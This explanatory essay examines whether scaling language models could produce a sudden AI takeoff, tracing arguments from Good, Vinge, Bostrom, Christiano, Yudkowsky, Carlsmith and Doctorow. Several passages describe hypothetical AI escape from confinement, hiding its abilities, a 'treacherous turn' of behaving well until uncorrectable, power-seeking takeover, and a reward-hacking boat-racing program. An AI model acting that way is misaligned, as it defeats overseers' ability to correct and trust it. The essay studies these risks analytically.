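# Could scaling language models cause a sudden AI takeoff? The horse-breeding analogy and the evidence

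## What do "scaling" and "takeoff" mean?

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict text. ChatGPT, Claude and most other AI products that people talk to run on language models. Some researchers expect that later models could improve so fast, once AI takes over improving AI, that human institutions could not keep up. In a book published in June 2026, the writer Cory Doctorow rejects this idea, arguing that more chips and more training data will not produce a superintelligence and that "no horse is going to foal a locomotive". The review *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety* quotes that line in order to dispute it.

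The two sides often misunderstand each other because "scaling" and "takeoff" both have a wide range of meanings. "Scaling" can mean one specific procedure or everything an AI laboratory does. People have used "takeoff" for events lasting minutes and events lasting centuries.

### How developers build a language model

Every language model is built on a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a parameter, and a large model has many billions of parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set the parameters' values in stages.

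In pre-training, the first stage, developers gather enormous amounts of text from across the internet, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. The network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, so the loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this over a vast number of examples. The parameters come to encode whatever regularities help with prediction, without anyone writing rules of grammar or chemistry into the network. The amount of calculation all this takes is called compute. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, and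 building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and is not much use for anything else. Further training, called post-training, makes it answer questions and follow instructions. Some of this is more imitation, on examples that developers have chosen. The rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and the algorithm strengthens the tendencies behind the attempts that earn a reward. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Automatic checks matter for the dispute because the reward then doesn't depend on any human having written the solution down.

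Reinforcement learning has also produced reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The Safety Report gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without this training immediately answers that it is a sugar cube. A reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line, then answers that it is a coffee bean. Writing out this working takes extra compute every time somebody uses the model.

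Developers can then turn the model into an agent by adding software that gives it a memory, a web browser and the ability to operate a computer, so that it plans, acts, checks the result and continues. Doctorow calls a language model "a word-guessing app", which describes the base model fairly well but leaves out most of what developers do afterwards.

### The narrow and the loose sense of scaling

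In its narrow sense, scaling means improving a model with more parameters, data and compute while keeping the method broadly the same. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, by the philosopher Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, treats 2018 to 2023 as the era of this kind of scaling. OpenAI multiplied the amount of pre-training by about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and Ord attributes the new abilities to doing more or less the same thing at ever larger scale, without a scientific breakthrough. This approach then stalled. GPT-4.5 increased pre-training by another factor of ten, and OpenAI quietly retired it.

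According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, laboratories had found that extra training in reasoning gave, for a time, comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, expected pre-training to resume once the easy gains from reasoning had run out. The Safety Report dates the shift similarly, finding that since January 2025 improvement has come increasingly from post-training and from compute used when models run.

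Whether this still counts as scaling is partly a matter of taste. Laboratories are still using compute to make models more capable, but they apply it to a different process. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, grants that longer thinking is often the more efficient use of compute for tasks a model can already solve, but adds that reinforcement learning also lets models do some tasks that they couldn't have done with any amount of extra thinking time.

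In the loose sense, scaling covers all of this plus any new methods the researchers find along the way. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI uses something like this sense when it credits its September 2026 model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

An argument against scaling in the narrow sense does not refute a forecast about scaling in the loose sense. The views of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, illustrate this. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling", in which every company followed the same recipe of putting more data and compute into a neural network. According to The Decoder's report of the conversation, he thinks that age is over and that progress again needs fundamental research. Doctorow could agree with much of that. Yet Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims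 to build safe superintelligence.

The confusion also helps the other side. Forecasters who cite the steady gains from GPT-1 to GPT-4 are relying on the record of a single procedure. Loose scaling depends on somebody finding the next method in time, and those earlier gains don't guarantee that anyone will.

### General AI, superintelligence and the models of late 2026

General AI (also "artificial general intelligence" or AGI) means a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. OpenAI's charter defines it more exactly as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is neither, because it can only play chess.

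*'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes the model likely marks the onset of general AI. GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that the company's newest general model runs for days on engineering work and directs hundreds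 of copies or helpers at once, sometimes more than a thousand. At the end of 2025, the Safety Report still listed multi-day projects and mathematics that needs novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do.

Ordinary paid work is a harder test. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In Anthropic's table, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 41.3%, up from 17.9% for the version before it, and GPT-6 Astra reaches 20.8%. These scores are hard to reconcile with "most economically valuable work", at least for now. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra in November, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks. However, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers saw the model get stuck in unproductive loops and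 abandon tasks too soon. OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements.

### Takeoff and its speeds

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) defines it more loosely, as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. The two transitions can happen at different times, since a very capable system might stay in a laboratory for some time before it influenced anything.

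The best-known scale of takeoff speeds comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He treated speed as the effort going into making the system smarter divided by how strongly the problem resists that effort. He expected the effort to grow during the takeoff and the resistance probably to fall. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, he concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely and a slow one possible. In current debate, "fast takeoff" is used more broadly, usually for anything from days to about a year, on the reasoning that institutions could not respond within that time.

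In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) contrasts a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration spread more widely, and expects the second. He defines a slow takeoff in a way that can be checked against world output, the total value of what the world economy produces. The takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

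A "slow" takeoff in this sense is still very quick. If output doubled from the start of 2030 to the start of 2034 and doubled again during 2034, the economy would have quadrupled in five years. That takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test but moderate on Bostrom's scale.

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for precedents by checking whether world output had ever doubled in some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. They found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although no earlier doubling had taken as little as 4,000 years, and the same pattern probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began. The Industrial Revolution does not meet the test. This evidence is weak because estimates of world output in 4000 BC are rough, but it suggests that a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be very unusual, though not unprecedented.

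Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of an invention is easier to build than the invention itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would already change the world a great deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

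One weakness of the test is that it measures the economy, and the economy can lag behind the technology. The essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines output in two parts, one that AI drives and one that it does not. If the AI part starts at 1% of the total and triples every year while the rest grows at 3%, then total growth in successive years is about 5%, 9%, 19%, 42% and 86%. AI has tripled its production every single year, but for the first two years a finance ministry would see little more than a good boom. (The path passes as slow, by about two months.)

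The speed of takeoff matters because it determines how people can prepare. In a slow takeoff, people can test systems somewhat below human level, see what goes wrong and involve governments, although the outcome then depends on what competing companies and states do. In a fast takeoff, safety methods have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever has the first system to take off may control what follows.

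### What "sudden" can mean

A takeoff might be sudden because AI's ability itself jumps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated Christiano on this question, compares this to getting the atomic bomb. A country either has one or doesn't, and no slightly worse bomb comes first as a warning. On this view, the decisive AI would come from discovering a missing ingredient, causing a break in the curve of ability.

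A takeoff could also be sudden in the sense of taking little time, which doesn't require a break in the curve. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which an AI's "effective IQ" starts at 0.1 and triples every year, reaching 0.3, 0.9, 2.7, 8.1, 24, 73 and 219. These values form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But about two thirds of the ability gained over the seven years arrives in the last one, which takes the system from well below an average person to beyond any person who has ever lived. The rise from 2.7 to 8.1 in year four might have drawn little notice, perhaps one paper in a minor journal. IQ is not really a quantity that can triple, so the example shows only the arithmetic.

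Some forecasts predict a fast takeoff without a jump in ability. Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff on the assumption that ability rises continuously with compute and better algorithms, estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman systems within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only a little higher than the one next to it. Evidence against a jump in ability therefore doesn't rule out a fast takeoff.

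Finally, a takeoff might seem sudden only to outsiders. The usual example is AlphaGo, the Go program from the company DeepMind. Readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that its development may well have been incremental inside the company, while the public saw a leap when it beat the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky adds two ways smooth progress could stay hidden. Regulators might keep useful but imperfect products such as self-driving cars off the market, so that the middle stages never show up in economic statistics, and an AI system with its own aims might pretend to be less able than it is. The second is speculative. A simpler obstacle already exists, since the Safety Report finds that outsiders know particularly little about the systems that AI companies use only internally, and those are the systems most likely to be doing AI research.

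## How did a thought experiment become a claim about human extinction?

People feared that machines would take over before anyone had explained how it could happen suddenly. In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Turing had described ways a computer might learn and improve, but I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with him on wartime codebreaking, introduced the idea of a loop in which machines design better machines.

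### Good and Vinge

Extinction was a possible outcome of the thought experiment from the beginning. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) imagined having a machine design a better machine. An "explosion" would then occur, people would hand all the problems of science over to machines, and the result would be either a utopia or "the extermination of the human race". To prevent the latter, he proposed giving the machines the aim of serving human beings.

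The version that people usually quote came six years later. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints the key passage along with Good's note that it grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasons as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
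3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, causing an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are safe, since a machine that beats everybody at everything also beats them at engineering. The fourth needs an extra assumption. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the fourth 2.5% better than the third, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever even 22% better than the first. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers rules this out by assuming that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in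 the ability to design intelligent systems. Whether AI research works like that is an empirical question. Good also didn't say how long each generation would take, and an explosion with twenty years between generations would alarm few people.

Good himself seems to have worried more about delay, since his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it more probable than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century, and he expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". His prediction about the circuitry has proved much more accurate than his date.

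Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added a date and most of the fear to the thought experiment. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected rapid change to follow, by analogy with evolution. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can test solutions in their heads instead of in the world over generations. A machine that ran such simulations much faster would outpace people in the same way. He thought the event might surprise even the researchers responsible, and imagined them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters".

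Vinge also argued that nobody could contain such a machine. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed physically confining superhuman systems and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by guards who think a million times more slowly. An hour for the guards would be 114 years for the prisoner, enough time to devise "helpful advice" that happens to lead to an escape. He thought laws would not help either, because every advance in automation is so valuable that a country that forbids it lets somebody else have it first. He called physical extinction one possibility and suggested it might not be the scariest, given how humans treat animals.

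The prisoner argument assumes that fast thinking is enough, and Vinge himself had doubts about that. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. He also described a scenario in which he would be wrong, where hardware progress levelled off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work, leaving very powerful computers in which nothing ever "woke up".

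### One project or many

Good and Vinge said little about who would have the first such machine or how far behind everyone else would be. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson compared this plan with the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968, Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals.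 He had an enormous head start in the most powerful technology of the century, but the tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also said that the gap between a winner and its competitors widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices and narrows when information leaks and competitors share standards. He thought that farming and industry had spread less unequally than earlier innovations in the history of life because information had come to leak more easily, and he expected this to continue.

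Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own further work. He thought this, together with advantages that build on themselves, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. An AI that rewrites itself changes the system doing the inventing, whereas the brains of Engelbart's engineers stayed the same.

The AI industry so far looks more like Hanson's picture. OpenAI and Anthropic build their systems by similar methods and released rival models within weeks of each other this autumn. But people did most of the research while this pattern formed, so it is only a weak test of Yudkowsky's prediction, which concerns what happens once machines do the research.

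### Bostrom's book and Christiano's objection

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned this material into a philosophical argument with explicit premises, which the argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* lays out. A superintelligence would have the means to control any resource on Earth, including people. Its abilities would not determine its goals, so a very intelligent system could still have a stupid goal (the "orthogonality thesis"). Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so systems with very different goals would all tend to acquire them ("instrumental convergence"). Together, these premises make human extinction a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. The standard example is an AI told to make paperclips, which could kill people without any hostility toward them, because it could use their atoms and they might switch it off.

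Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff is less developed than his case for danger. One reader quoted in *Superintelligence 6* objected that part of the takeoff case depends on "overhangs", meaning stocks of computing power or written knowledge that already exist when the right program arrives. An overhang can be used up only once, and the reader suspected that AI had already used up both. That left the expectation that the effort going into AI would grow enormously, which has come true, but over a decade and in public view.

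In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano still treated the problem as urgent but rejected a sudden jump in ability, arguing that slightly weaker AI would come first and already change the world. Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the chimpanzee, which shares most of the human brain's design but has far less than a tenth of our impact. He concluded that a small change in design can produce a huge change in ability. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimps for technological usefulness, whereas AI companies try to make every model useful and so should find the useful intermediate stages that evolution skipped. Yudkowsky answered that the evolutionary record still shows such a jump is possible, and that a developer might come across one whatever the company was aiming for.

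Language models have proved useful long before matching people at everything, which supports Christiano's view of the intermediate stages but doesn't exclude a later jump. In a comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own economic test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of this came from cases close to the boundary. He had become less worried about discontinuity, and put the probability of something like an abrupt leap below 10%.

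### From takeoff to extinction

Even if Good was right and the explosion happens, people might still be fine. Yudkowsky told Hanson in 2008 that a mind could be more powerful than all its competitors and still be friendly, if it did not kill people or tell them what to do. An argument that takeoff would lead to extinction therefore needs further premises about what the systems aim at and whether anybody can stop them.

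The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote the most careful statement of these premises in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power. He then estimated the probability of each step toward catastrophe by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had occurred.

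| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
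| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The product is very sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and six at 50% give less than 2%. People who think the danger is greater complain that splitting a claim into many steps makes it look unlikely, because readers lower each probability a little and forget that the fifth step is less surprising if the first four have happened. I'd treat the table as a list of points on which people can disagree.

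The third step claims both that the systems have goals and that those goals are wrong. A common objection to the first claim is that a language model predicts text and has no goals. But companies now sell agents, because customers want to hand over whole jobs without supervising every step. An agent can be dangerous in Carlsmith's sense without having desires, just as a chess program can work towards checkmate without wanting to win. It is less clear that an agent's goal would outlast its task. A takeover would probably require many copies of a system to pursue the same goal for weeks or months, which is much more than a programming job requires.

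OpenAI gave a simple demonstration of wrong goals in 2016. It trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points went with winning. The program instead circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets. It outscored human players by about 20% without ever finishing the race. One objection is that language models are different, since they learn from human writing and understand quite well what people mean by "win the race". The reply, based on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is that a system can understand what people want without acting on it, and that training rewards whatever behaviour scores well. But the thesis shows only that a very capable system could have bad goals. Much of the disagreement about extinction is over whether the systems companies actually train will have such goals, and the thesis gives no reason to think they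 will.

The argument doesn't involve malice. Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who is suing several AI companies over copyright, dismisses the usual stories of evil machines as the "Skynet fallacy". But in *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) considers catastrophe much more likely to come from failed alignment than from malignant machines. Failed alignment means that an AI's aims don't match what people intended.

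### Does intelligence bring power?

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski attacked the next step in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016. The text is on his blog, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). He began with the physicists at Los Alamos, who had to work out in 1945 whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They could rule it out because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. He then listed what he thought Bostrom's argument required:

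- thinking minds exist, and they run on ordinary physics;
- minds much better than human ones are possible;
- computers can still become much smaller and faster;
- an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, without years of schooling;
- whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself.

Cegłowski accepted that each of these sounds modest, but raised several objections to the conclusion. He pointed out that Stephen Hawking could have known everything about cats and still been unable to get an unwilling one into its carrier. He argued that a brain surgeon can't find the part of the brain responsible for surgery and operate on it to become a better surgeon, because brains are too interconnected, and artificial minds may be too. He also thought that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as belonging to single minds, when most human ability is spread across a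 civilisation.

The example of Hawking and the cat is a good objection to the idea that intelligence works like magic, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because Hawking could have asked somebody else to pick up the cat. An AI system with money or a talent for persuasion could also get people to act for it, and a system that can copy itself need not remain a single mind. The surgery argument was stronger in 2016 than it is now, because AI systems can now write the code that trains their successors without knowing which parameters do what. How much this speeds up AI development is a separate question.

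The comparison with Los Alamos can neither establish nor rule out a runaway, because nobody has laws of intelligence from which to calculate whether one will happen.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* points out that Bostrom's superintelligence gains its decisive advantage largely because it arrives within days or hours, before any institution can restrain its growth. A takeoff lasting years would give it no such lead. Carlsmith's version doesn't require a fast takeoff. People might gradually hand over control of factories, markets and weapons because each transfer benefits them, and later find that they can't take it back.

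### Would people correct the mistake?

The most natural reason for optimism is probably that engineers normally notice a product's faults and fix them. If AI systems begin to misbehave while they are still weak, their developers can retrain them, restrict them or turn them off, and a visible accident would frighten everyone else into being more careful.

Bostrom's reply is the "treacherous turn". A system with bad goals that understands its situation would behave well as long as people could still correct it, so good behaviour in testing would be poor evidence about what it would do later. The difficulty is that good behaviour is then compatible with either view, so the reply can be tested only if somebody can catch systems behaving differently when they believe nobody is watching, or can read their goals directly from their internal workings. A system would also presumably be bad at deception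 before it became good at it, and a gradual takeoff would give people longer to catch it at that stage.

Competition is the more ordinary problem. A company that finds a fault may patch the visible symptom and carry on, because stopping would mean losing its lead. The essay *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well overall, though it isn't clearly safer. People gain experience with weaker systems, but more companies also end up with powerful ones, so there are more chances for something to go wrong.

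Humanity could lose control of AI completely without going extinct. Carlsmith's last two steps concern humanity's permanent loss of power, which could leave billions of people alive. For extinction, the systems would also need to kill everyone, either because people were in the way or as a side effect of using the planet for something else. Public debate tends to merge these outcomes, but someone can reasonably think permanent loss of power is much more likely than extinction and still want to prevent both.

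### Slow adoption

Other critics accept that AI will be transformative but doubt that it can transform things quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position for this November's models in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes.

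Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. They go on to ask how regulators could make testing faster. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and give the resistance to self-driving cars as a case where delay does harm.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, thinks much of the remaining disagreement about danger comes down to how quickly general AI would change the physical world. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) observes that many people who are relaxed about extinction now expect general AI within a few years. They are relaxed because they expect it to take far longer to change the physical world. She suggests making the difference precise by supposing that AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers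 in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asking how many years of progress at the old pace those fields would then make each calendar year. People who agree on when general AI will arrive still expect different futures if one answers "two" and another "a hundred".

The claim that the economy will adopt AI slowly is well supported, but it is much less reassuring about a takeoff, which could happen inside a laboratory without waiting for hospitals, schools or law firms to adopt anything. A company that uses AI to improve AI doesn't need a regulator's approval to test a new training method, and it can immediately use a better model to help build the next one. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* begin this way. Yudkowsky's point about regulators keeping the middle stages out of economic statistics also applies here, because slow adoption might only deprive people of a warning.

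Kapoor and colleagues' second argument does apply inside the laboratory. Most measurements of AI research ability use tasks where a program can check the answer, and the researchers see a growing gap between performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. That rejection is better evidence against an imminent takeoff than anything about clinical trials. But it applies only to the agents tested, and the group plans to repeat the test as models improve.

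Adoption might still matter as a source of data. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) cites Tom Reed's argument that in most fields outside programming, the data needed for superintelligence will only come from using AI throughout the economy. A laboratory can easily measure whether a result from a small experiment holds up in a large one, but it is much harder to measure whether a better score means a model is better at anything people care about. In ronbodkin's model, systems that outperform the top experts arrive in June 2027 if AI improves equally fast at judging both, and in February 2029 if it improves slowly at judging the second. These rates of improvement are guesses, but under them the need for contact with the real world delays the takeoff by twenty months and doesn't prevent it.

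### The idea enters politics

For most of its history, this was an argument among a few hundred people. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did many leading researchers. Some critics saw the companies' signatures as marketing. The statement includes nothing about takeoff or how extinction would happen, so people who disagreed about every premise above could sign it.

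Butterick notes that by September 2026 the subject had reached the opinion pages of *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, after employees of an AI company posted gloomy messages about human extinction. That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. In November Casar made a narrower ban his priority for the next Congress. It would cover AI that builds better AI, the loop Good described in 1959.

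The same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay on the difficulties of governing AI around the world. According to the essay, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

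## What does the horse-breeding analogy claim?

Doctorow first made the comparison in passing in *Full Employment*, a July 2020 column in the science-fiction magazine *Locus* about whether automation would cause mass unemployment. He wrote that he could see no path from continuous improvements in machine learning to a general AI, just as he could see none from continuous improvements in horse-breeding to an internal combustion engine. He gave no argument for this, and his conclusion about jobs didn't depend on it. He thought there would be no mass unemployment even if somebody produced a general AI the next day, because coping with climate change, including moving coastal cities inland, would keep everyone busy for 200 to 300 years.

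The sentence was fairly cautious. Doctorow called machine learning "admittedly impressive", and he said that he didn't see a path, which is a weaker claim than saying none exists. He also supposed, for the sake of argument, that a "fundamental breakthrough" might produce a general AI.

### The blacksmith's engine

That November, Doctorow set out the argument behind the comparison in *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results*. Doctorow described machine learning as a tool for statistical inference, which finds things that tend to occur together in a body of data. If a phone's owner usually types "darling" after "hey", the phone starts to suggest it. A face detector works from shapes that people have labelled as faces. Doctorow called this "theory-free", meaning that the program contains no account of what a face is or why two things occur together. This is why doorbell cameras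 sometimes mistake melting snow for a stranger and alert their owners.

He thought a theory-free program could not detect its own mistakes. If the police stop and search Black people more often, they will record more crime in Black neighbourhoods, and a program cannot infer from the arrest figures that the searches produced the pattern. Other facts never get into the data. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz saw one man wink at another, and could only find out whether it was flirtation, aggression or dust in the eye by asking them.

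Doctorow then replaced the horse breeder with a blacksmith. People understood pistons and the expansion of gases long before they had internal combustion engines, but hammering metal isn't precise enough to make one. A superb smith might beat out a usable piston after many failures, but the engine would still run badly. Making it reliable took casting and machining, not better hammering. Doctorow concluded that "machine-learning is metal-beating" and that it is wishful thinking to hope consciousness will "fall out of" better statistics.

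The analogy of a smith making an engine with hammers is better than the one with horses. A horse breeder never gets even a bad engine, but the smith does. He makes real progress before it stops, and much of what he knows remains useful after the method changes. Somebody who expected hammers to produce a good engine would have been right that one would be made but wrong about the method.

Doctorow also made a stronger claim than he had in July, writing that "there is no path" from incremental improvement in statistical inference to understanding. His examples show that the programs of 2020 lacked causal knowledge, but not that no program could learn any from data. Text is a difficult case for his argument because people write down their theories. A program that learns to predict essays on why arrest figures are misleading has at least been trained on the explanation.

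### From engine to locomotive

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Doctorow (2023) applied the statistical argument to it in *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble*, without using the horse analogy. He agreed with a podcast that ChatGPT was a sophisticated form of autocomplete. Autocomplete is conservative, he added, because it predicts that people will do tomorrow what they did yesterday, and when someone types something new, it suggests the average of what everyone else would have typed. He thought ChatGPT was as unreliable as earlier autocomplete, and cited the case of Alexander Hanff, whom ChatGPT had falsely told that he was dead, giving a plausible link to an obituary that didn't exist.

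Doctorow used the analogy again in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Commentators were presenting the affair as a fight between people who wanted to slow AI down and people who wanted to speed it up. In *The real AI fight*, a post on his blog Pluralistic, Doctorow objected that both camps shared the strange belief that adding compute and data to a next-word predictor will eventually create a conscious being, which will then become a "superbeing". He compared this to breeding faster and faster horses in the hope of getting a locomotive. His shortest version, that a horse will never foal a locomotive, is on page 149 of his June 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*.

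Replacing the engine with a locomotive changes the comparison a little. Horses and locomotives do the same job, so we can compare their speed or pulling power directly. Breeding improves horses on these measures, and the question becomes where that improvement stops.

The other half of the comparison, the thing that would never arrive, changed more. In July 2020 it was general AI, by that November it was understanding and consciousness, and in 2023 it was a conscious being that turns into a superbeing. The book puts consciousness and superintelligence side by side. Washington Monthly's reviewer, Anita Jain, quotes its statements that a conscious being isn't a "word-guessing app" with more words and more computing power, and that chips and training data won't make a superintelligence, and she finds that they settle the matter. Doctorow was still joining the two ideas in July 2026, when he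 told the interviewers of This Is Hell!'s *How To Think About AI Before It's Too Late* that it was absurd to debate whether the program might end up "waking up and becoming God". But a system could become extremely capable without becoming conscious, and an argument against machine consciousness doesn't rule that out.

Doctorow objects to one supposed route to superintelligence, not to the possibility of machine minds. In the 2023 post he called himself a materialist, who believes that physics and chemistry make him who he is, and accepted that people might one day build something that replicates the process. He also praised a human rights group for using a language model to extract police officers' names and roles from the files of wrongful convictions. He restated his objection without the horse analogy in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (April 2026) and linked to the 2020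 column, so his view seems not to have changed in those six years.

### The monkey in the tree

Critics of AI made much the same objection decades before language models. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy", which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted. Dreyfus defined it as the belief that researchers have been moving along a continuum towards AI since their earliest programs, so every improvement, even a trivial one, brings them closer. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

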